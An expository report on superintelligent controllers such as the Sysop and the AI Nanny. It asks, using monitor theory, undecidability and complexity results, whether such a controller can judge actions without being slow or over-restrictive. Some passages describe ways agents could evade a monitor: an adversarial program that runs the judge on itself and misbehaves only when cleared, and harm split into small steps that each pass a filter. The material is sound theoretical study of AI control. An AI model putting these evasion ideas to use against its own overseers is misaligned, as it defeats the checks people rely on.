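# Can a superintelligent controller judge every action without becoming slow or restrictive?

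## The proposal and the objection to it

Several writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have proposed putting one very capable machine in charge of preventing disasters. In the boldest versions the machine is a *superintelligence*, a mind far more able than any human in practically every field. It watches people, companies and other AI systems as they go about their business, and steps in when one of them is about to do something terrible. The idea is appealing because if technology keeps making great destruction easier, somebody will eventually misuse it, and with a supervisor strong enough to stop anyone, the world would not have to trust everyone.

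A practical objection is that, to stop only the harmful actions, the machine has to identify them before they happen, and that could take a long time. If it makes everyone wait while it decides, life under it will be slow, and if it refuses whatever it has not yet cleared, it will forbid many harmless actions.

In this report, a *controller* is a system with the power to stop any action by the agents under it and the task of stopping the harmful ones. An *agent* is any person, AI system or organisation whose actions the controller judges. A *judgement* is the controller's decision to allow, block or keep examining a proposed action. An action is *friendly* if it does not cause the harms that the controller exists to prevent. This last definition is incomplete until someone specifies those harms, and the choice affects how hard the controller's job is.

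### The Sysop Scenario

The purest version of the idea, and one of the oldest, is the *Sysop* (short for system operator) described in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The Sysop is a single superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. Yudkowsky called it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Programs on an ordinary computer can reach the disk or the network only through the operating system, and physical actions would go through the Sysop in much the same way. It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent too, unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. Yudkowsky's examples of requests it would refuse are killing someone, using more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, and upgrading a person against that person's will.

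Yudkowsky argued for having only one superintelligent controller by discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most of humanity lives as software inside *polises*, computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. Egan's polises are independent and live in peace, and Yudkowsky complained that the book never explains why, since one aggressor is enough to start a war and weapons far outpaced defences in the twentieth century. He also doubted that the real world could reach such an arrangement safely, and compared the attempt to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligent AI founds its own polis, with its own idea of good behaviour, most may be benign, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor that consumes everybody who is not already protected by another superintelligence.

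Strong defences would create a different problem. If nothing can break into a polis, no outsider can break in to stop its rulers from creating trillions of conscious victims in order to torture them. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis". The arrangement therefore has a problem whether attack or defence wins at the limit of technology, and Yudkowsky thought either could.

A controller underneath all the polises would deal with both. Communities could still run their own local systems on top of it, which Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", but the controller would intervene if anyone tried to use one to create and abuse another mind. If Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to stay as they are, the Sysop would keep a presence there too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", in case somebody tried to build a hell polis, or even to create an AI capable of torment on a home computer. To police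 home computers, the controller would have to look inside running programs and distinguish a suffering mind from ordinary software.

Anyone who dislikes supervision will find this oppressive, and Yudkowsky addressed this objection in a footnote. For people who strongly disliked the appearance of interference, the interface to the Sysop could become transparent. They could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled until they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, which would produce an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky offered this picture only to show that a power able to do anything need not be meddlesome. He called it incredibly anthropomorphic and said that it sounded like a child's fantasy.

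That seems right as far as it goes, but the example depends on the controller recognizing, in time, the one step at which a long series of innocent steps becomes dangerous. The error message appears well after the man has picked up his first piece of glass and just before he has a working weapon. That step is easy to identify when a laser already points at a house. It would be much harder to identify with a microbe in a culture dish, a loan, or a speech.

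Yudkowsky treated the Sysop as "subgoal content", worth having only for what it leads to, and not as a moral axiom. The Friendly AI, not the programmers, would decide for or against it. He would lose his reason for expecting a Sysop if the aggressor and the hell polis were shown not to be real problems, or if a Sysop were shown not to help with them. He also treated his opponents' slogans as factual statements, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. If these are true, on his account, a Friendly AI would favour many independent civilisations. (He put on the same list the claim that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, which does not look like a factual statement.) The objection that a Sysop would be slow or restrictive is also a claim about what would happen under a Sysop, so if it is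 true, it counts against the Sysop by Yudkowsky's own standard.

### Controllers with a narrower task

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more modest and temporary. His *AI Nanny* would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, both online and physical, and would control a huge number of robots. Many of its built-in goals concern its own conduct. It must not change those goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence, and it must hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. It may stop the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, which include abolishing disease and practical scarcity. Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*,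 also allowed for a version that would hold off the *Singularity* (here, the arrival of dramatically superhuman intelligence) permanently.

In his 2011 article, Goertzel acknowledged several problems with the Nanny. Installing one would require either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or a single party acting alone. The Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of staying open to the possibility that it has misinterpreted them. Goertzel, who described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, also called the idea "relatively offensive", but compared it to government, which he considered offensive but necessary.

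One of the goals Goertzel gave the Nanny is a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Read literally, this makes the Nanny's work harder than it first appears, because before it closes a laboratory it has to forecast both what the laboratory's work would lead to and what several billion people would think of the closure.

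Goertzel explained how the Nanny would recognise a dangerous technology in time by comparing it to a friendly, highly intelligent person who supervises the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The analogy is fair as long as the gap in ability lasts, and part of the Nanny's job is to maintain that gap for 200 years. The Sysop can't rely on such a gap, because it offers to make its inhabitants superintelligent. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) found promise in the Nanny but were not sure that it could work. It would need precisely specified goals to stop rival AIs without harming human interests, and they could not say how much easier those goals would be to specify than the goals of an AI with more freedom to act.

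The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a *singleton* is more general. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of what it governs. A Sysop would be a singleton, but so would a sufficiently strong world government with no AI in it. The definition does not specify what the agency watches or which acts it forbids. In an early mailing-list post, Bostrom remarked that the hypothesis does not specify goals either, and that a singleton might adopt the goal of letting humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion. In the abstract of the published paper, he allows for good, bad and neutral singletons, and writes that a good one is attractive because it could solve coordination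 problems that may have no solution among many independent powers.

Bostrom was more specific about how control might work in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers universal surveillance as protection against technologies that would let a few people devastate civilisation. In his sketch, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings as they come in, and human officers investigate whatever it flags.

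The strength of the objection depends mostly on how much each scheme requires the controller to judge, and how quickly. A dangerous research programme usually runs for months or years, so a Nanny can spend a week judging one with little loss. Universal surveillance has to keep up with people, who act in seconds and minutes. The Sysop has to keep up with everything, including other superintelligences and whatever runs on their computers, so if the objection works against any of these designs, it works against the Sysop.

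### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Whether an action is friendly depends on its consequences in the context in which the agent takes it.
2. Working out those consequences takes more time or computation than most actions leave.
3. A controller that must answer before it knows the consequences can make the agent wait, block the action, or let it pass.
4. As the number of agents grows, the controller has more actions to judge, and the actions also affect one another, which makes each judgement harder.

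Therefore a safe controller is slow or restrictive.

The dependence on consequences is plausible for most serious harms. The same laser can burn down a house or repair a retina, and nothing in the beam distinguishes the two uses. But some rules can be enforced without forecasting consequences. Yudkowsky worried that minds able to copy themselves might multiply into poverty within seconds. He suggested dividing the Solar System equally among the six billion people alive at the time and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power. To enforce that, a controller needs an accurate ledger and very little foresight. How far the first premise holds therefore depends on how the builders fill in the blank in the definition of a friendly action. A controller that enforces property and consent has an easier task than one that must prevent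 catastrophe however it might arise.

Where consequences matter, the controller needs a *horizon*, a limit on how far into the future it examines them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the ethicist Wendell Wallach asked how any machine that reasons about consequences should decide which effects to count, and whether there is a procedure for stopping, since an action's effects cascade through interactions that never end. A short horizon misses slow harms, and a longer one takes more computation.

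Yudkowsky had considered the same problem for an AI that checks its own actions. Such an AI should look well ahead before it drops a refrigerator out of a third-storey window, but it hardly needs to think before opening a bottle of Coke. Decisions that it makes thousands of times a second "will necessarily have very small predictive horizons". He proposed that the AI first run a quick test of whether an action could do large, irreversible damage, and save the detailed forecast for actions that the test flags. People seem to do this by instinct. The proposal casts doubt on the word "most" in the second premise, since most actions may well be as harmless as opening a Coke. It also makes safety depend on the quick test. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the AI looks no further ahead for the refrigerator than for the Coke, it will miss even the most obvious consequences, however good its intentions.

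However fast a superintelligent controller thinks, whether it can keep up depends on its speed relative to the agents it judges. Human supervisors already can't keep up in some areas. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the examples of high-frequency trading programs, which decide within fractions of a second and leave no time for a person to intervene, and missile defence systems, whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A superintelligent controller could easily keep up with such a trading program, but with agents that think as fast as it does, it would be in roughly the position human supervisors are in now.

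The premise about many agents is not strictly necessary, since the other three already lead to the conclusion, but it answers anyone who proposes giving the controller a bigger computer. If the number of agents grows with the available hardware, the load grows too, and the controller also has to judge actions in combination. Two people can each do something harmless, one by ordering a chemical and the other by renting a room, and together produce a bomb. Yudkowsky described a version of this inside a single mind, which he called *autonomic blindness*, in which an AI never decides to wipe its memory, but a million small decisions each clear one block of it, and none is large enough to trigger an alarm. He expected builders to solve the problem almost automatically, because a mature AI would understand its own workings and notice what its parts were doing. If they did not, his fallback was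 to send real-world actions through a single gateway for inspection, which he conceded "might seriously hamper the AI". There is less reason for optimism about a controller over a society, since the small decisions are made by other minds, some of which may be hiding them.

A controller that does not yet know whether an action is safe can make the agent wait, forbid the action, or let it through. In conversation, the objection tends to include only the first two options. With the third, the controller can be both fast and permissive. Human societies mostly work this way: the police let nearly everything people do pass without checking it first, and respond afterwards. The objection's conclusion still holds only because it is about a *safe* controller, and letting unknown actions through is not safe.

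Whether that is a fair move depends on the stakes. It would be absurd to insist that a controller prevent every theft, and one that let some thefts happen and fully compensated the victims would be a great improvement on any existing police force. But the Sysop is meant to prevent catastrophes, and in Yudkowsky's deck of cards one bad card is enough to cause one. The reason for having a controller is therefore also a reason for it not to be permissive about actions that might be the bad card. This need not rule out such actions completely. Somebody could set a *risk budget*, the total probability of catastrophe they are willing to accept over all the actions the controller allows in a given period, and let the controller take risks within it. Other proposals would relieve the controller of part of the work, for instance by having agents keep one another in check.

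### What counts as slow, and what counts as restrictive

A controller can be slow in *latency*, the time between an agent proposing an action and receiving an answer, or in *throughput*, the number of judgements the controller can complete per second. A controller that spends an hour on every case but works on a billion cases at once has high throughput, but each agent still waits an hour for an answer.

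Too little throughput, on the other hand, always turns into latency eventually. Suppose that agents propose 1,000 actions a second and the controller, which takes them in order, can judge 900. The backlog grows by 100 every second. After an hour, 360,000 actions are waiting, and a new one will wait 400 seconds for its turn. After a day the wait is over two and a half hours, and it keeps growing as long as the agents propose actions at that rate.

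How much delay is acceptable depends on the action. A planning application can wait a month, but a driver who wants to brake for a child cannot wait a second. When permission comes too late to be useful, the delay has the same effect as a refusal, so a slow controller becomes a restrictive one. Whatever happens in place of the action during the delay is the *fallback action*. For example, the car keeps moving, or the surgeon stands over an open patient. A controller that treats waiting as the cautious choice is assuming that the fallback is harmless.

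For now, we can measure restrictiveness by counting the controller's mistakes. A *false block* is a harmless action that the controller stops, and a *false pass* is a harmful action that it allows. A controller is *permissive* if it blocks few harmless actions, and maximally permissive if it blocks only what safety requires. Counting is crude, because it gives a blocked joke the same weight as a blocked vaccine and leaves out whether people are free under a controller that could stop them but seldom does. But it shows how quickly small error rates add up. If an AI agent takes a thousand harmless actions a second and the controller wrongly blocks one in a thousand, the agent is blocked about once a second.

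A *sound* judge never gives a false pass, whatever else it blocks. A judge that blocks everything is sound, and it answers instantly because it computes nothing. So if inaction is harmless, a safe controller is possible, but nobody would want to live under one that blocks everything. The objection concerns how much examination, and therefore how much waiting, it takes to turn each false block into a justified permission without letting a catastrophe through.

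## What a judge of actions can decide in principle

A controller might be slow because the right judgement takes a long time to work out, or because no amount of time would produce it. Computer scientists have proved several results about the second case. How these results apply to a controller depends on whether it is judging a single movement, a plan, a program or a whole agent.

### The unit of judgement

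Suppose a robot asks for permission to turn its metre-long arm half a degree clockwise, which would move its hand about nine millimetres. The movement might bring a cup of tea to a patient's lips or switch off the patient's ventilator, and a controller that knows only the angle cannot tell which. A movement this small is friendly or unfriendly only as part of a plan, so the controller has to find out the plan and may as well judge that instead. Once it has approved serving the tea, it only has to check that each turn of the arm fits that plan, without forecasting the consequences.

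Realistic plans include conditions. The robot will serve the tea unless the patient is asleep, and it will call a nurse if the patient chokes. With enough conditions, the plan becomes a program that specifies what the robot does in every situation it might meet. An AI agent is roughly a program that keeps running, taking in new information and acting on it. A controller that judges programs or agents makes far fewer judgements than one that judges movements, but each judgement must be right about situations that have not arisen yet.

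### What a controller can enforce by stopping things

The simplest controllers make almost no forecasts. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program would do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens".

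A rule is a safety property only if each run of the program obeys or breaks it regardless of what other runs would have done. A run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt it at the first attempt to send. A general rule against leaking secrets is not a safety property, because whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

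A monitor also can't enforce rules of the form "something good eventually happens". Schneider considered a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. The rule is never permanently broken, since the seller might still deliver tomorrow. With a deadline, the breach happens at a definite moment, so "Nobody may be kept from a resource for more than ten seconds" is a safety property. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. For the same reason, the controller can't keep a promise that no agent will wait more than a second for its answer just by stopping people.

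Most of the Sysop's rules are refusals, which a controller can enforce by blocking actions. Blocking is less effective against death by neglect. If a surgeon walks out halfway through an operation, the harm comes from her doing too little, and halting her makes it worse. The AI Nanny's goal of abolishing disease requires the Nanny to do things itself.

Schneider also pointed out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule than necessary still enforces the original one, though it may also halt harmless runs. In the extreme case, a judge that blocks everything enforces the rule but halts every harmless run.

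A controller that can do more than halt a program can enforce somewhat more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also insert actions and hold them back. Such a monitor can let the program continue as if each action had gone through, while keeping the actions in a queue until the sequence as a whole is acceptable, much as databases handle transactions. The monitor can then enforce a rule that anyone who uses a system must eventually carry out an audit, because nothing the user does takes effect until the audit. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, given a few technical conditions, this technique works for any rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly if it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. With two or more resources, it fails for the rule that whoever opens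 a resource must eventually close it, because users can overlap so that at least one resource is always open.

Pretending also requires that nobody outside needs to see the action. As Ligatti and colleagues noted, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. Most physical actions have the same problem, since a robot can't feel whether it has touched a cup unless its arm has really moved.

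Despite these limits, a monitor can enforce some rules that no judge could check in advance. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checking programs before they run with watching them as they run. One example is a rule against writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. No algorithm can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can enforce the rule by looking one step ahead and intervening when the program is about to do so.

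This weakens the objection's first premise. The controller does not need to know where a series of actions is leading if the harm is itself a recognisable act that it can stop at the last moment, as with Yudkowsky's laser. With an engineered microbe, however, the last step the controller could stop may come months before the first illness, so to prevent the harm it has to judge in advance where the actions are leading.

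### Why there is no perfect judge

The *halting problem* is the problem of determining, for any given program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm gets every case right. If one did, somebody could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program would run forever if the algorithm predicted that it would stop, and stop if the algorithm predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

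*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to show that a perfect judge of harm cannot exist. The proof relies on *Turing machines*, simple mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any calculation a real computer can.

1. Assume that there is an algorithm, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D and always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether running R on D will harm people.
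2. Choose any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if that calculation ever finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
3. The calculation cannot hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful exactly if T halts on I.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T halts on I, and this would work for every T and every I. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so Harm does not exist.

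The proof makes no assumption about how clever the algorithm is, so it applies even to a superintelligent controller, as long as the controller is a computer of some kind.

The programs in the proof are contrived, and a controller could ban every program that contains the harmful routine with little loss. Harmful programs are seldom so easy to identify in practice, but a more general result covers them too. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem does not apply to questions about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting.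 Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad because it includes properties like this one. So a controller can enforce any checkable rule about what code looks like, but Rice's theorem is an obstacle to enforcing rules about what the code will do.

### What a sound judge has to leave uncleared

The controller in the objection only has to be sound, which means it never passes an action it should block. A perfect judge would also never block an action it should pass. The same mathematics limits how permissive a sound judge can be.

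*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial program that contains a copy of the judge, runs it on the program's own code, and misbehaves only if the verdict is favourable. A sound judge can never clear this program, so the program never does any harm. Blocking it is therefore, strictly speaking, a false block, but hardly an unfair one, since the program would do harm if the judge approved it.

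The judge also fails to clear infinitely many other harmless programs, which need not be adversaries of this sort. The argument uses the earlier programs that run T on I and then do harm if T halts. An algorithm can eventually list every harmful one. It runs the first program's calculation for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding a program to the list whenever its calculation halts.

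No algorithm can list all the harmless programs. If one could, we could find out whether T halts on I by running both lists until the program appeared on one of them, which would solve the halting problem. Now suppose a sound judge with unlimited time examines all these programs in the same interleaved way. Because the judge is sound, the programs it clears form a list of harmless programs. If that list left out only finitely many harmless programs, adding them by hand would complete it, which is impossible. There are therefore infinitely many harmless programs that the judge never clears.

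If the controller has to answer eventually, it blocks those programs, and if it may keep examining them, some wait forever. The objection's conclusion is therefore a theorem for arbitrary programs, and a faster computer doesn't change it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a similar result from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any formal framework strong enough to reason about a fully general AI, some safe systems cannot be proven safe.

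### How far the theorem reaches

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that even in the best case there will be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", and that mathematics limits how far one AI can guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. The second conclusion is too strong if the controller may block any action. The paper counts a machine as containable only if the controller stops it when it would do harm and leaves it alone otherwise, and the proof rules out meeting both conditions in every case. A judge will therefore make mistakes, but the designer can choose which kind, and a sound judge errs only by blocking harmless actions.

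*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about a particular program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem, and engineers have formally verified that an operating system does what it should. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, but CSER replied that builders could design one that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

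That is a good reply for someone building one AI. It helps a controller less, because a controller has to judge whatever its agents propose, and the Sysop's inhabitants may want to run anything. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubted that verification methods for restricted classes of programs could ever cover machines that take in the state of the world and work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. A controller can still refuse to consider programs written in a form it can't check. That would make its task decidable, but it would also restrict its agents.

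The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2 to the power *M* different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, though deciding can take an astronomical amount of computation. Melo and colleagues concluded that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger one, and checking the bigger one takes a bigger one still. Their adversary also needs at least as much computing power as the judge, because it runs the judge on itself, so agents much smaller than the controller can't use this trick. The Sysop's inhabitants could use it if they grew comparable in size to the Sysop.

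A finite horizon makes a question decidable, just as finite memory does. Hamlen and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether a program terminates within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so there are only finitely many inputs to try, and the judge can run the program for 100 steps on each. Whether a program will do harm within the next thousand steps is decidable for the same reason, as long as the judge can recognise the harm and has an accurate model of whatever the program acts on.

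Some of the harmful programs that a horizon leaves out don't matter, because no computer could run them long enough to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and one with six states that runs for more than 10 to the power 36,534. If somebody added a harmful routine to run after the six-state machine halts, the program would count as harmful in the proof, but no computer will ever reach that routine. A horizon can also leave out practical threats. A program that does nothing for ten years and then attacks is easy to write, and it passes any test that covers only the first nine years.

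Designers can also build agents that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues suggested starting from a finite set of parts with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The infinitely many systems that can be built this way all have the property. Their example is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a stack of layers does too, and the network always finishes. A designer can then run a judge on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless substitute.

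The guarantee covers only one output at a time, but an AI agent runs a model in a loop, where each output leads to the next input. Melo and colleagues noted that the loop may never halt, and that it may violate a standard that each output meets by itself. They proposed a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of rounds. That restores decidability but doesn't settle how much of an action to judge at once. A filter that approves nine millimetres of movement at a time can approve every step on the way to the ventilator switch. Harmlessness is also harder to guarantee than halting, because combining harmless parts does not always preserve it, as with the chemical and the rented room that together make a bomb.

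The proof does not show how common the hard cases are. Alfonseca and colleagues observed that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that any of them is safe, and that this has so far been fine in practice. They were unsure whether the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. According to CSER, writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is reassuring about ordinary software, but some of the agents a controller oversees will be trying to get past it, and they would make that effort. An honest agent could often make a plan easier to check by stating it more plainly, so a controller may be able to refuse many of the hard cases with little inconvenience to anyone else. How many honest plans would stay hard to check is an empirical question that computability theory cannot answer.

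### Yampolskiy's case against control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is much more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humanity cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI", which will never be completely safe. He thinks this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake, where "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also puts the burden of proof on those who think the control problem can be solved. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they put resources into solving it, but that nobody has published a proof that this one is solvable even in principle.

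Yampolskiy focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who can handle that can handle any easier case. He accepts that some cases are easy, such as a noughts and crosses program that never changes, which people can fully control and can verify from its source code. He also regards assuming a single superintelligence as a simplification, since several would be harder to make safe.

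Yampolskiy's paper quotes an objection to this kind of argument from Yudkowsky, who wrote that calling Friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, and that a single counterexample would refute it. This seems right, and the theorems above do not establish such a claim. They show that no single method sorts all programs correctly, but many programs could still be provably safe. The objection does not show that any of those programs is a superintelligence, so the question remains open, and Yampolskiy can fairly reply that an open question is a poor basis for building a superintelligence.

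The claim about partial safety is less convincing. A controller that cut the yearly probability of catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in a million would be very valuable, even though some risk of extinction would remain. Some risk remains under every policy, including never building the controller.

Yampolskiy worries about whether people can control a superintelligence, whereas the Sysop is a superintelligence that controls everybody else. The proposal raises both problems, because someone has to check the Sysop before switching it on. CSER's reply is more useful for that check, since the Sysop would be one particular program and its builders could write it with verification in mind. It might still be too complicated for them to verify in practice, and if it rewrote itself, they would have to verify the changes too. The Sysop would then have to judge whatever programs its inhabitants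 choose to write, and its builders would have no say in how those programs are written unless they set requirements in the rules of citizenship.

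## What one judgement costs to compute

If the horizon is finite, a controller can in principle work out whether an action will do harm, but the calculation may take too long to be useful. The objection's second premise is that it usually takes too long. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, offers a way to test that premise.

### How the work grows with the problem

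Complexity theorists count steps of computation instead of seconds, because a faster machine carries out the same steps in less time. They study how the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger.

A controller examining a plan of *n* actions needs only *n* checks if each action is harmful or harmless by itself. If two actions can be harmful together, like ordering the chemical and renting the room, the controller also has to check all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If any combination might be harmful, it has to check 2 to the power *n* combinations, because each action can be either in or out. The table assumes a computer that makes a billion checks per second.

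| Actions | Pairs | Combinations | Time to check every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 435 | 1.07 billion | about a second |
| 60 | 1,770 | 1.15 billion billion | about 37 years |
| 90 | 4,005 | 1.24 billion billion billion | about 39 billion years |

The number of pairs grows *polynomially*, meaning that it stays below a fixed power of *n*, in this case the square. The number of combinations grows *exponentially*, doubling with every extra action. In the same time, a computer a billion times faster could check all the pairs in a plan about 32,000 times as long. It could check all the combinations in a plan with only about 30 more actions, because thirty doublings multiply the work by roughly a billion. It would take just over a second to check the 60-action plan and 39 years to check a plan with 90 actions.

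Theorists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a polynomial number of steps. For many important problems, nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems are intractable. *PSPACE-complete* problems, which a computer can solve with modest memory but perhaps enormous time, are probably harder still.

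### The cost of moral perfection

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) seems to be the first analysis of ethics in these terms. It found that consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and deontologism, which judges them by rules and duties, are equally complex, and that hedonism is less complex than either.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined many more problems. For ethics based on outcomes, he first gave the machine an imaginary oracle that reports the moral value of any outcome in a single step. Finding the best single action is then easy, because the machine can ask about each one. Finding the best plan is intractable, because a plan may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so the machine has to ask about every combination. Four possible actions give 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters.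 Ten actions give 1,023 plans, or nearly ten million if the order matters. (Stenseke introduced the idea with a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but revolting together. His preprint says that trying every salad from 60 ingredients, at a billion a second, would take 37 billion years. The correct figure is 37 years, as in the table.)

Real machines have no oracle, so they must forecast outcomes themselves. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Stenseke drew one for a runaway trolley, with eight variables that include the weather and whether the station staff are stressed. Computing the probability of the last event takes polynomial time in a simple chain, where each event has one cause, but it is NP-hard in an arbitrary network because each event may depend on many others.

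The problem gets harder when the world keeps changing and the machine sees only part of it. Planning under these conditions is PSPACE-complete for a finite period and undecidable for an unlimited future, like the problems about arbitrary programs in the previous section. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children. The manager loses track of any child nobody is watching, and that child may get into mischief. The general problem of allocating attention in this way is intractable to solve, even approximately. A controller that could inspect only some of its agents at a time would face the same problem.

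With rules, a machine could make each judgement in a single lookup if it had stored the right response to every possible situation. Somebody would first have to fill in that enormous table correctly, and the machine would still have to recognise which situation it was in. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways and might recognise few of them.

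Stenseke also estimated how much computation it takes to follow a version of the Golden Rule that considers other people's preferences. The number of checks is the number of possible actions, times the number of preferences each person has, times the number of people. With ten actions, a hundred preferences per person and eight billion people, that is eight trillion checks, which would take a little over two hours at a billion a second. That is manageable, but the machine would first need information on how every action affects every preference of everyone on Earth.

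Stenseke found further intractable problems in logic, learning and games between several agents, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is reasonable if a perfect machine must find the exact best answer to every such problem in a practical amount of time. He focused on exact answers because a strict reading of moral theory demands them, and because it is hard to say how far an acceptable approximation may be from the best answer.

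A controller can do its job without being morally perfect, because it only has to recognise when a proposed action would cause one of the harms it exists to prevent. That is much easier than finding the best possible action.

### Checking one plan

The standard the controller applies determines how much easier its task is. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyses how much computation it takes to judge an existing plan. In its model, a finite list of facts describes the world, and the judge knows exactly what each action does and when outside events will happen. Nothing is uncertain, so the judge can find out where a plan leads by running through it once.

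If the standard is deontological, the judge only has to check that no action in the plan is wrong in itself, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. If the standard is utilitarian, a plan is permissible only if no other plan would lead to a better result, so the judge has to search the alternatives before approving it. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so judging a single plan can be as hard as finding a good one. The same is true of a standard based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids an agent both to cause harm and to let avoidable harm happen.

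The closest match to a controller's task is a standard that Lindner and colleagues call *do-no-harm*. A plan violates it if the plan ends in a harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the actions. Suppose a nurse bandages a bleeding patient and then tears the bandage off. The patient ends up bleeding, as he would have if she had done nothing, so the harm shows up only when her plan is compared with one in which she just applies the bandage. In general, the judge doesn't know in advance which actions to leave out, and a plan of *n* actions has 2 to the power *n* possible versions, counting the full plan and the empty one. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is *co-NP-complete*, so it almost certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm.

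Proving guilt under this standard is easier than proving innocence. Given the actions to leave out, the judge can run the shortened plan once and see that the harm is gone. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof that would work for every innocent plan. A sound judge has to do the harder task, because it must be certain that a plan is innocent before approving it.

A judge could avoid most of this computation by accepting more mistakes. In the same model, it could run the plan once and block it if any harm is present at the end, whatever the cause. That would be quick and sound, but it would block a rescue that saves four people and fails to reach a fifth. If the judge also ran the empty plan and blocked only harms that inaction would have avoided, it would allow the rescue, but it would also allow what the nurse did.

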